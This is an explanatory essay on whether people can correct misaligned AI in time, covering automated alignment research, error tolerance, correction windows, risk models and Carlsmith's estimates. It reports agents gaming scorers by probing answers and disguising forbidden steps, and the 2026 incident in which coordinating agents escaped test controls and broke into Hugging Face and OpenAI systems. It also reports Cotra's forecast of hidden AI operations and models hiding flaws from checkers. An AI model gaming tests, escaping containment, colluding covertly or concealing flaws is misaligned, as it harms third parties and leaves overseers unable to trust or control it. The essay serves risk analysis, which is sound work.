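In an experiment published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues tested AI agents on a research problem that resembles supervising superhuman AI, in which a small, weak model has to train a stronger one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. Two members of the team spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

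The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, while another method worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it gained only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied it badly. The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were correct.

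In a larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

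Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven problems that people worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea made little difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

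The most relevant test of the plan to have each AI align its successor used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the measured safety gap. Its best set had only about 2,400 examples. Anthropic's own full training closed 72%. The comparison covers only the ten failures in the study, so it is weak evidence about the model's alignment as a whole.

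The monitors caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck. In others, the agent copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden step. None of the methods reported in the study came from a cheating attempt, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

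Both experiments support the first step of Carlsmith's plan, since AI can already do useful alignment research when a test measures success. They hardly address the objection that people can't recognise good alignment research, because the results were scored by a benchmark. Someone still has to decide what to measure, which Wen and colleagues expect to become the main bottleneck, and nobody can write a benchmark for a dangerous behaviour they haven't thought of. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only in tasks that last days, so each experiment would take much longer, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability even with plenty of AI help.

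*Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends that companies compare how much AI speeds up their safety and capability research, for example with staff surveys and tests of AI on both kinds of work. These figures would show directly whether safety research is falling behind, but a count of finished safety projects would not show how many reached the wrong conclusion.

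## How much error could be survived?

If safety research falls behind capability research, some seriously flawed AI systems will probably get past the people checking them. The consequences then depend on error tolerance, which has four parts.

| Part of error tolerance | If tolerance is high | If tolerance is low |
|---|---|---|
| How far a system's aims may be off | Roughly right is good enough | A small difference from human aims leads to disaster |
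| How often systems may fail | Thousands of failures a year do little lasting harm | One failure is too many |
| Whether people can reverse a failure | They can stop the system and repair the damage | The system resists repair, or the damage is permanent |
| Whether failures strike together | Systems fail at different times and in different ways | One flaw makes every copy fail at once |

How many failures people can tolerate depends mostly on whether they can reverse them. Chatbots give wrong answers every day, but people can ignore or correct most of them. If a single failure could kill everyone, even one a century would be too many.

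Simultaneous failures are a particular problem with AI because thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 1% chance of failing seriously in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail each year, and the chance that as many as 50 fail is negligible. If one shared flaw causes all the failures, nothing goes wrong in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 copies fail. The average is ten failures a year in both cases, but a company that can repair 50 systems a year can easily handle only the first. In the second case, the company might also mistake decades without a failure for proof of safety.

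### Do people get only one chance?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that nearly all the danger comes from the first critical try, because developers can't correct a system that has already killed them. They therefore have to work out alignment on weak systems, whose mistakes are harmless and can be corrected, and hope that it carries over to systems whose mistakes are fatal. Yudkowsky expects many problems to appear only in the dangerous systems. For example, a system has little reason to fake good behaviour until it is capable enough to benefit from it. Developers also can't keep building only weak systems indefinitely, because competitors will catch up and build more capable ones.

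Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle, and that people could solve it the way they solve other scientific problems if they had a century and unlimited retries.

Paul Christiano replied the same year that people do have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky often blurred this with the claim that people can't learn much about alignment from experiments and failures before that try. Christiano instead expected ordinary research, with plenty of trial and error, to teach people a lot.

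The two claims lead to very different odds. Suppose ten separate flaws could each ruin the first critical try, and developers who have never seen a flaw in practice have a 50% chance of preventing it. If none of the ten shows up in weaker systems, the chance of preventing them all is about 0.1%. If eight show up early and developers fix them, only two remain, and the chance rises to 25%. Developers get one critical try in both cases, but a longer correction window improves their odds by giving more of the flaws time to show up beforehand.

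If Christiano is right, it is also worth looking for flaws on purpose. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes research on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately misalign to study the problem and test remedies. The article also reports that the belief that alignment has to work the first time has been waning. It quotes an argument that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, because models are expensive, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed smoothly. If so, developers may face a series of increasingly risky tries rather than a single critical one.

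Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, holds a view close to Christiano's. In a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Shah expected people to see most problems coming and thought they could already work on the main ones, such as overseeing superhuman systems. He still saw some risk that AI would stop behaving well once it became powerful enough to take over.

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is less reassured by what people have learned so far. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. Developers have already seen models take on misaligned characters, but he considers this the easy version of the problem because people could readily verify the misalignment. So in the example above, the eight flaws that developers fix may be the ones that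 are easiest to see.

Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky but also sees a serious risk of disaster. According to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises his view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. People can learn from failures only if they take the time, and Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until their security and alignment methods are ready.

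### Are slightly wrong values enough for disaster?

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay "Value is fragile" argued that a future shaped by almost-human values could be worth almost nothing, because human values have many parts and losing just one could ruin the rest. A powerful AI that shared all of them except the dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. An AI that valued discovery and beauty but not conscious experience might fill the universe with discoveries that no conscious being would enjoy.

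Whether a missing value is fatal depends on how values combine. Suppose people value ten things, but an AI knows about only nine and divides all its resources evenly among those. If the contributions of the ten values add together, and each grows with the square root of the resources spent on it, the result is still 95% as good as the best possible one. If the contributions multiply, the missing value contributes zero and the whole result is worthless. Yudkowsky's examples are cases where values seem to multiply.

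Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, published several counterarguments in 2022. One is that people's values also differ, and might still differ after long reflection, so "human values" covers a range. A future run by an AI within that range might be no worse than one run by some other person. Another is that AI can learn complicated things from examples without leaving out an essential part. Image generators, for example, draw convincing faces without omitting the nose, although nobody wrote down a full description of a face.

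One reply is that a generator produces typical faces, while a powerful AI might search for whatever scores highest by its own standard. When researchers search for the image that an image-recognition program rates highest, they often get a pattern no person would recognise. Another reply is that an AI may understand human values very well without being motivated by them. Grace's points are therefore strongest for systems that imitate good behaviour or pursue limited tasks, and weakest for a system that pursues one goal as far as it can.

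The required precision also depends on how much power the AI has. Yudkowsky's essay concerns an AI that determines the whole future, but people could tolerate larger errors in a system they can still overrule. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* that an AI with quite alien motivations could still be safe if it follows instructions in the situations where disobedience would be dangerous. Yudkowsky's own standard in 2022 was much lower than perfect values. He would have accepted a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. His pessimism about survival therefore doesn't depend on the claim that value is fragile.

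Geoffrey Irving thinks nobody will be able to specify a superintelligence's goals precisely before it is too late. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says people are "not going to make it" if they have to hit a precise target. He hopes that the target is broad and that training partly corrects itself. A model that starts close enough to good behaviour would then help produce training data that moves its successors closer still, though one that starts too far away could move them further away.

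### Can people correct a system after release?

In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith treated correction as a separate step in the argument for catastrophe. He estimated the chance of each of six steps, assuming the earlier ones had happened. By the fourth step, misaligned AI systems have sought power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. He gave a 40% chance to the fifth, in which the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. He therefore thought people would more likely than not recover even from very costly failures.

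Carlsmith's six steps together came to about 5%, though he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. If correction were impossible, his original numbers would have given about 13%.

Carlsmith's reasons for hope include early accidents that frighten people into taking more care, and other AI systems that help contain a misaligned one. But a fast takeoff would leave little time for either. Developers might also punish the bad behaviour they saw without finding its cause, which may produce a system that behaves badly only when nobody is watching. And a company that fears falling behind its competitors may put a system back into use before anyone understands what went wrong.

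### What happened in July 2026?

Three companies disclosed incidents in the summer of 2026 that tested people's ability to correct AI systems. The largest began at OpenAI during a test of how well its AI agents could hack. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the company ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and organised themselves, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

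The agents were trying to cheat on their test. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, they got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research network. On 19 July, eight days after the agents first gained control of a Hugging Face server, a security alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate. The next day, OpenAI connected its own case to the Hugging Face intrusion, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

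OpenAI could have caught the problem earlier. Staff saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that sighting was. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and agents built another within days. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

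OpenAI then locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some training, isolated its test systems more strictly and required monitoring for its more capable models. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. When OpenAI published its account in late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

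The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. The earliest cases dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all hacking tests on the day it found the first signs and said it would expand its monitoring. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August.

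These incidents can be read as showing that correction works. People noticed the failures, stopped them and changed their methods, and one company's disclosure helped another find its own problem. OpenAI says no customer data was affected. Both companies had also switched off protections they use in their public products. When OpenAI later repeated a version of the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, attacks on infrastructure could be more than 100 times rarer. Even agents running on the same model did not all fail together, since some of the OpenAI agents refused to take part. In Anthropic's cases, the oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic expresses "cautious optimism" but warns that three incidents are too few to establish a trend.

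Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an independent investigation of the OpenAI incident, sees it as a warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that the attack feels more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Many agents took risks with their own tasks to help the group, and about 7% of the records the investigators studied contained disguised actions. The agents made little effort to hide from people because they were trying to fool an automatic scorer. Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, and doubts that people will get another warning this clear.

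One commenter listed possible routes from there to a takeover, such as biological weapons or a robot coup, and thought most would not be available within six months. Another pointed out that Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the hidden operation. In Cotra's scenario, the takeover comes later, as the operation spreads to newer models and people hand more of the company's work to them. ABC News reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave a similar time frame in September, when he warned that without more work on safeguards, large groups of agents could gain control of the internet within six to twelve months.

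The incidents are good evidence that people can recover from failures by agents that have narrow aims and make little effort to hide. They are weak evidence about more capable agents, partly because people can study only the failures they survive, so the record will contain only successful corrections until one fails. The evidence on other parts of error tolerance was worse than expected. Serious failures happened at more than one company, and hundreds of agents failed together because they influenced one another as well as because they shared flaws.

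### Does safety have to hold forever?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, compares a controllable superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such a superintelligence would have to stay safe forever, through every upgrade, attack and new situation, and he thinks no software can meet that standard. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, compares AI to the jet engine. Engineers made jet engines reliable over decades by testing them and correcting faults, without first proving they would be safe, and LeCun expects AI to become safe in the same way.

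LeCun's comparison works for failures that leave engineers alive and in control, but Irving argues that alignment failures may not leave them in that position. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalls that DeepMind trained versions of its Go program, AlphaGo, that seemed superhuman when they played against themselves but lost badly to a human. The developers noticed, changed the training and tried again. They could not have done that after an alignment failure that let a model take over.

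Irving imagines that each new generation of superhuman AI has a 20% chance of a capability failure and a 20% chance of an alignment failure. Over five generations, the capability failures would set developers back about one generation. The chance of getting through all five without an alignment failure would be only 33%. Irving accepts that people "don't get exactly one shot", since current models provide some limited evidence.

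Yampolskiy's argument also assumes that the danger never shrinks enough. If the chance of an irrecoverable failure is *c* each year, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *c*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of irrecoverable failure | Survival over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% every year | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 93% | 86% | 86% |

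Yampolskiy is right that any fixed yearly chance of disaster, however small, eventually leads to one. But a yearly chance that keeps halving can leave an 86% chance of survival, however long the future lasts. Safety can therefore last without being perfect if the yearly chance of disaster keeps falling fast enough.

The table also assumes that the yearly chance is known. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is safe for good and a 50% chance that it carries a 2% risk every year. The average risk in the first year is again 1%, but the chance of surviving a century is 57% instead of 37%. Each year survived would also be slight evidence that AI is safe for good.

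Several things could make the yearly chance fall. Developers could find the causes of failures and remove them from every later model, as LeCun expects. Defenders could use AI to fix weak software, leaving a rogue system fewer ways to spread. Companies could have differently trained models monitor one another, making the models less likely to all fail together. The biggest fall might come from getting past the most dangerous period. If most of the risk comes from moving to each new level of capability, the risk would drop sharply once trustworthy systems were supervising the rest, or once governments agreed to stop at a level that people could control.

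But the yearly chance of irrecoverable failure could also rise while AI systems become better behaved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose the yearly chance is 0.1% today, and that each year serious failures become half as common but the share that nobody can undo triples. The yearly chance would then grow by half each year and reach about 0.5% after four years, though people who counted only serious failures would think AI was getting much safer.

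## What happens when the four answers are put together?

The danger at the end of a correction window depends on how many flaws are left and how many the world can survive. A small calculation illustrates how all four answers combine to affect that danger, but its numbers are invented, so it isn't a prediction.

Suppose AI systems contain *F* serious flaws when the correction window opens. Each round of finding and fixing takes *c* months and removes a share *v* of the flaws that are left. The window lasts *T* months, and the world can survive *K* remaining flaws. Developers have time for *T*/*c* rounds, so they succeed if

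*F* × (1 − *v*)^(*T*/*c*) ≤ *K*

Takeoff speed determines *T*, and error tolerance determines *K*. Verifiability determines *v* and also affects *c*, because slow checks make rounds longer. Timelines matter mainly through *F*, because researchers have more years to remove flaws in advance if advanced AI arrives later.

With 100 flaws at the start and three months per round, the window has to last this long:

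| Share of flaws removed per round | If the world can survive 10 flaws | If it can survive 1 flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 months | 20 months |
| 20% | 31 months | 62 months |

When each round removes half the flaws, three rounds leave 12.5 and a fourth would leave about 6, so the count reaches ten after about 3.3 rounds, or ten months. With the weaker checks, reaching any given count takes 3.1 times as long. Lowering error tolerance from ten survivable flaws to one therefore adds ten months with the stronger checks in the first row and 31 months with the weaker checks in the second.

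No number of rounds brings the count of flaws to zero, so if a single flaw would be fatal, developers can only make it unlikely that one remains. Reducing the expected number of flaws to 0.1, which means roughly a 10% chance that any remain, takes 30 months with the stronger checks and 93 with the weaker ones.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites the AI Futures Model's forecasts for a comparable period, the step from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. The medians range from 9 to 18 months, which is long enough only for the easiest case in the table. But the forecasts are very uncertain, and their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

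### When can more time make up for poor checking?

In this calculation, a weak check repeated often enough does as well as a strong one. That stops being true if some flaws escape every check people have. If *u* is the share of flaws that do, the rounds remove only the other flaws, and *u* × *F* flaws remain however long the window lasts.

| Hidden share of the 100 flaws | Window needed to leave 10, removing 50% of visible flaws per round | Window needed, removing 20% |
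|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 31 months |
| 5% | 13 months | 40 months |
| 9% | 20 months | 61 months |
| 15% | No window is long enough | No window is long enough |

More time can make up for poor checking only while there are fewer hidden flaws than the world can survive. As the gap between those two numbers shrinks, developers can leave fewer visible flaws unfixed, so they need much more time.

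With 15 hidden flaws, even the decades Ben expects between superhuman AI researchers and superintelligence would not be enough unless people used that time to invent new kinds of checks. If a new method exposed half of the hidden flaws at the start, a 16-month window would be long enough with the stronger checks. Greater error tolerance would also help. If better containment let the world survive 20 flaws, developers could leave all 15 hidden ones in place and would need only 12 months to deal with the rest.

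### What does a later arrival change?

Suppose earlier research halves the number of flaws from 100 to 50. If each round of correction removes half the remaining flaws, this saves one round, or three months. If each round removes only a fifth, it saves about nine months. Early research is therefore most useful to people who expect checking to be poor later. If halving the flaws takes two years of research, a month of the correction window is worth eight months of research when each round removes half the flaws, but only 2.6 months when each round removes a fifth.

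The answers on verifiability and error tolerance can change whether an early arrival with a slow takeoff is safer than a late arrival with a fast one. Suppose an early arrival leaves 100 flaws and 12 months to fix them. A late arrival gives researchers time to reduce the flaws to 25 beforehand, but leaves only three months to fix the rest.

| Share of flaws removed per round | Flaws left after an early arrival and slow takeoff | Flaws left after a late arrival and fast takeoff |
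|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 13 |
| 20% | 41 | 20 |

The early arrival is safer than the late one if checks are good, but more dangerous if they are poor. Two people who agree about dates, takeoff speeds and the value of early research could therefore still disagree about whether to hurry, because they disagree about verifiability.

Early research may also remove only the flaws people can already see. If 15 of the original 100 are hidden, all 15 will remain when the window opens. In that case, research into new checks would be more useful than more repairs. Better checks help even when no flaws are hidden. Raising the share of flaws removed per round from 20% to 50% cuts 21 months from the window needed to get down to ten flaws, more than twice what halving the starting number of flaws would save.

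Nobody knows how quickly early research reduces the danger. McAleese assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate, reasoning that later discoveries are harder but the field is growing and its experiments become more relevant as dangerous systems get closer. At the guessed rate of one percentage point a year, halving a 50% risk would take 25 years.

### What if AI speeds up both capability and safety research?

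Suppose AI makes capabilities advance ten times as fast, so a ten-month window lasts one month. AI also does 70% of each round of safety work ten times as fast, but people still have to do the rest, which is hard to check. A three-month round then takes 3 × (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 10) = 1.11 months, so developers have time for only 0.9 of a round. The table uses the stronger checks, with no hidden flaws.

| Speed of capability progress | Length of window | Length of each round | Rounds completed | Flaws left |
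|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 months | 3 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 2 times as fast | 5 months | 1.95 months | 2.6 | 17 |
| 5 times as fast | 2 months | 1.32 months | 1.5 | 35 |
| 10 times as fast | 1 month | 1.11 months | 0.9 | 54 |

The second row matches METR's estimate of the current speed-up at Anthropic, if that doubling applied throughout the window. In the last row, safety work goes 2.7 times as fast as before, but developers still leave more than five times as many flaws because capability research has sped up more.

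Only the ratio between the speeds of capability research and safety research affects the result. If capability research went ten times as fast and safety research seven times as fast, 20 flaws would remain. If capability research went twice as fast and safety research didn't speed up at all, 32 would remain, even though the takeoff would be much slower.

Better checks could compensate for the lost rounds, but each full round would have to remove 92% of the flaws to leave only ten after 0.9 of a round. Faster AI can't make up for the lost rounds, because the human part of each round takes 0.9 months however fast the rest becomes.

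### What does the calculation leave out?

The calculation treats all flaws as equally serious and sets a sharp limit on how many the world can survive. A more realistic version would give each remaining flaw some chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. If that chance is 1% and the flaws are independent, the world has a 90% chance of surviving ten of them and a 58% chance of surviving 54. If each flaw's chance is 10%, the odds of survival fall to 35% and 0.3%. The checks may also find the least dangerous flaws first, so the number of flaws could fall much faster than the danger.

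New models bring new flaws. If developers add ten flaws each round, the count settles at 20 when a round removes half of them and at 50 when it removes a fifth, because at those counts repairs also remove ten flaws per round. To get down to ten flaws, developers could add no more than five per round in the first case and two in the second. A slow takeoff therefore helps in two ways if it also means fewer new models per round.

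AI systems might conceal flaws from the people checking them. Suppose one in five apparent repairs only teaches a system to hide the flaw. After 20 months with the stronger checks, people would see one flaw while about 20 others stayed hidden. The developers' records would look the same as if every repair had worked.

The formula also counts unfinished rounds as partial progress. With a tenfold speed-up, the first round would end just after the window closed, so if repairs work only once a round is complete, all 100 flaws would remain.

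Finally, nobody would know *v* in advance. Suppose the window lasts 20 months, and it is equally likely that every round removes 50% of the remaining flaws or that every round removes 20%. One flaw will be left in the first case and 23 in the second, so there is a 50% chance of exceeding a limit of ten. A planner who uses the average, 35%, will expect about six flaws to be left and will miss this risk.

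### Does a more detailed model give similar results?

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the period from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. At any moment, the monthly rate of catastrophe is

(*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*)

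Here *h* is the danger of using the current model for a month, *k* is the danger of each step to a more capable model, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. This knowledge reduces all later danger by the same proportion, much as each round in the simpler calculation removes a share of the flaws.

In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research with the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later danger, or about 23% in three months. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, the danger would halve every 2.9 months. These rates are close to the 20% and 50% per round in the simpler calculation, but that doesn't confirm either set of numbers. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, and Gan chose the rate to reproduce two judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The first is that a full-speed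 takeoff would last 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and the second is that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would reduce that chance to about 40%.

Gan asks whether a regulator could promise both to keep the monthly danger below a limit and to delay development by no more than a year, the time a rival might need to catch up. Without any safety knowledge, the last model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Bringing it within the limit means halving the danger about 5.8 times, which takes at least 17 months of nothing but safety research. The takeoff and the permitted delay add up to 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, there isn't enough time for it and no plan can keep both promises.

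Companies also have to develop the models, so a workable plan needs safety research to be more productive than that. In one of Gan's plans, the company spends the first year entirely on safety and then follows its original development schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have taken half of its computing power a year earlier takes only an eighth. This plan works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe.

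Gan's model, unlike the simpler calculation, accounts for the fact that a slower takeoff keeps each dangerous model in use for longer. Slowing down therefore reduces the total risk only if safety research is productive enough to outweigh the extra exposure. Early in takeoff, when models are least dangerous, the extra exposure adds little risk. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start adds 0.018 to the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over time) but reduces the hazard of the rest of takeoff from 1.386 to 0.493, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%.

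The length of takeoff also depends on companies' choices. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan compares three companies racing each other with the same three following a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research. The rule lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 69, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If the companies still race but must each use a quarter of their computing power for safety, the chance falls only to 54%.

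Extra time helps so much in Gan's model partly because the model includes no flaws that checks can't find. In the model, enough safety knowledge can reduce any danger almost to zero, so a long takeoff always gives people a way to make AI safe if the research is productive. If 15% of the danger were hidden from every check, neither a slower takeoff nor extra safety research would remove that part.

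### How did Carlsmith combine the steps?

Both models follow a process over time, whereas Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied the probabilities of the six steps mentioned earlier. His argument concerns advanced AI systems that make plans and understand how power works in the real world.

| Step, all by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
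|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
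| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first step in Carlsmith's argument is a forecast of dates. Verifiability affects the third step, because developers are less likely to use a misaligned system if tests expose its faults. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless systems actively deceived people. The fifth step concerns error tolerance.

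Takeoff speed is not a separate step, but it affects several of the steps. A faster takeoff leaves less time for correction and, as Carlsmith notes, may give whoever is ahead a bigger advantage. His 40% for the fifth step is therefore an average over different speeds. For example, it could combine a 30% chance of a fast takeoff, in which the problem grows out of control 80% of the time, with a 70% chance of a slow one, in which it does so 23% of the time. With these invented figures, someone who became certain of a fast takeoff would have to raise the fifth step to 80%, which doubles the total to 10%. A fast takeoff also means fewer early warnings, which makes the fourth step more likely. Raising that step to 85% as well brings the total to 13%.

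Dates cause a similar difficulty, because the third step should also become more likely if such systems arrive sooner. If they arrive in 2028 rather than 2068, researchers lose 40 years in which to make alignment easier. Someone who now considers the first step certain might change only that step, from 65% to 100%, which raises the total to 8% but leaves out this effect.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his result was unstable. With low and high estimates for each step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also tried a three-step version, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He didn't think this did much to rule out bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

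### When does multiplying probabilities mislead?

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if serious flaws slip past the checks and nobody can undo the damage. Both are more likely in a fast takeoff, which has a 50% chance of happening. Within each kind of takeoff, the two are independent.

| | Flaws slip past | Nobody can undo the damage | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 80% | 80% | 64% |
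| Slow takeoff | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 50% | 34% |

Multiplying the average chance that flaws slip past (50%) by the average chance that nobody can undo the damage (50%) gives 25%, but the true chance of both is 34%. The second 50% is too low when flaws have slipped past, because the chance of a fast takeoff is then 80% instead of 50%. This raises the chance that nobody can undo the damage to 68%, and 50% × 68% is 34%.

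*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that probabilities can be multiplied even when the events aren't independent, as long as each probability takes the earlier events into account. People find it difficult to estimate probabilities this way. Carlsmith warned that he might have treated his steps as "less correlated than they are" because it is hard to imagine how much one would have learned if the earlier ones had come true. To estimate the fourth step, someone who thinks the third is unlikely has to suppose they were wrong about it, and then ask what else they were probably wrong about.

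The error from multiplying average probabilities grows with the number of steps. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and there are six steps, each with an 80% chance of happening in a fast takeoff and a 20% chance in a slow one. Each step averages 50%, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%, but the true chance that all six happen is 13%, about eight times as high.

Dependence between the steps can also make catastrophe less likely. Frequent failures might frighten governments into preparing, so that people are best at undoing damage in the worlds where flaws slip past most often. Suppose flaws slip past 80% of the time in one world and 20% in the other, but people can't undo the damage in 20% of cases in the first and 80% in the second. The chance that a flaw slips past and the damage can't be undone is then 16% in each world. Multiplying the averages would again give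 25%, which is too high here. Anyone who combines the steps therefore has to explain why they are connected as well as how strongly.

Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that people who multiply many uncertain probabilities underestimate how likely it is that the risk is low, because one low factor is enough to make the whole product low. In the two-factor example, if each factor is independently set at 80% or 20% with equal chance, there are four equally likely worlds, with risks of 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%. The average risk is 25%, but three of the four worlds are fairly safe. If takeoff speed makes both factors high or both low, only half of the worlds are fairly safe. The argument is therefore weakest where a common cause affects most of the steps, as takeoff speed seems to in Carlsmith's list.

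A chain of steps also leaves out catastrophes that skip one of the steps. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the example of people gradually and permanently losing power without any single great disaster, and says that an estimate must include such routes separately. Carlsmith acknowledged that this made his total a lower bound, and suggested adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking cases that don't fit all six steps.

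### Can a map of the disagreements do better?

A map can show how one answer affects several others, which a single chain leaves out. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), an early attempt, maps the main routes by which a self-improving AI might seize control from humanity, so that people can see which events to watch for and where they might intervene.

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps much more of the debate, extending a diagram of disagreements by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah with published arguments and discussions with experts. Its sections cover how people might build human-level AI, whether it would then improve suddenly or gradually, whether training might produce systems with their own goals, how safety research could help, and how people might lose control. An arrow from one question to another means that an answer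 to the first should change someone's estimate for the second, whether or not one causes the other. The map also distinguishes between aligning an AI system before it arrives and correcting it as problems appear, which is roughly the difference between starting with fewer flaws and having more time to remove them.

The project's software can also calculate with probabilities, so a reader could enter a fast takeoff once and see its effect on every later question. With Carlsmith's list, the reader would have to work out each change separately. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) uses language models to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into similar networks. This reduces weeks of work to minutes, though Meyer says the results are still imperfect.

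The drawback is that such a network needs many estimates. If each of the four questions had only two possible answers, someone would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe for all 16 combinations. With three possible answers each, there would be 81. Nobody has observed any of these combinations through to the end, so nearly all the estimates would be personal judgements. People who disagree could at least see which estimates they disagree about.

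Most researchers have not gone this far. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), work on catastrophic AI risk is still mostly qualitative, and authors usually convey their uncertainty by describing several scenarios instead of modelling it. Connections between failures are also hard to represent. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes methods for failures that strike several AI systems together as the most important to develop, because current methods often examine one system at a time. Such connections would make *K* hard to define in the simpler calculation, because a world that can survive ten separate flaws might not survive two that trigger each other.

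## How do the main positions combine their answers?

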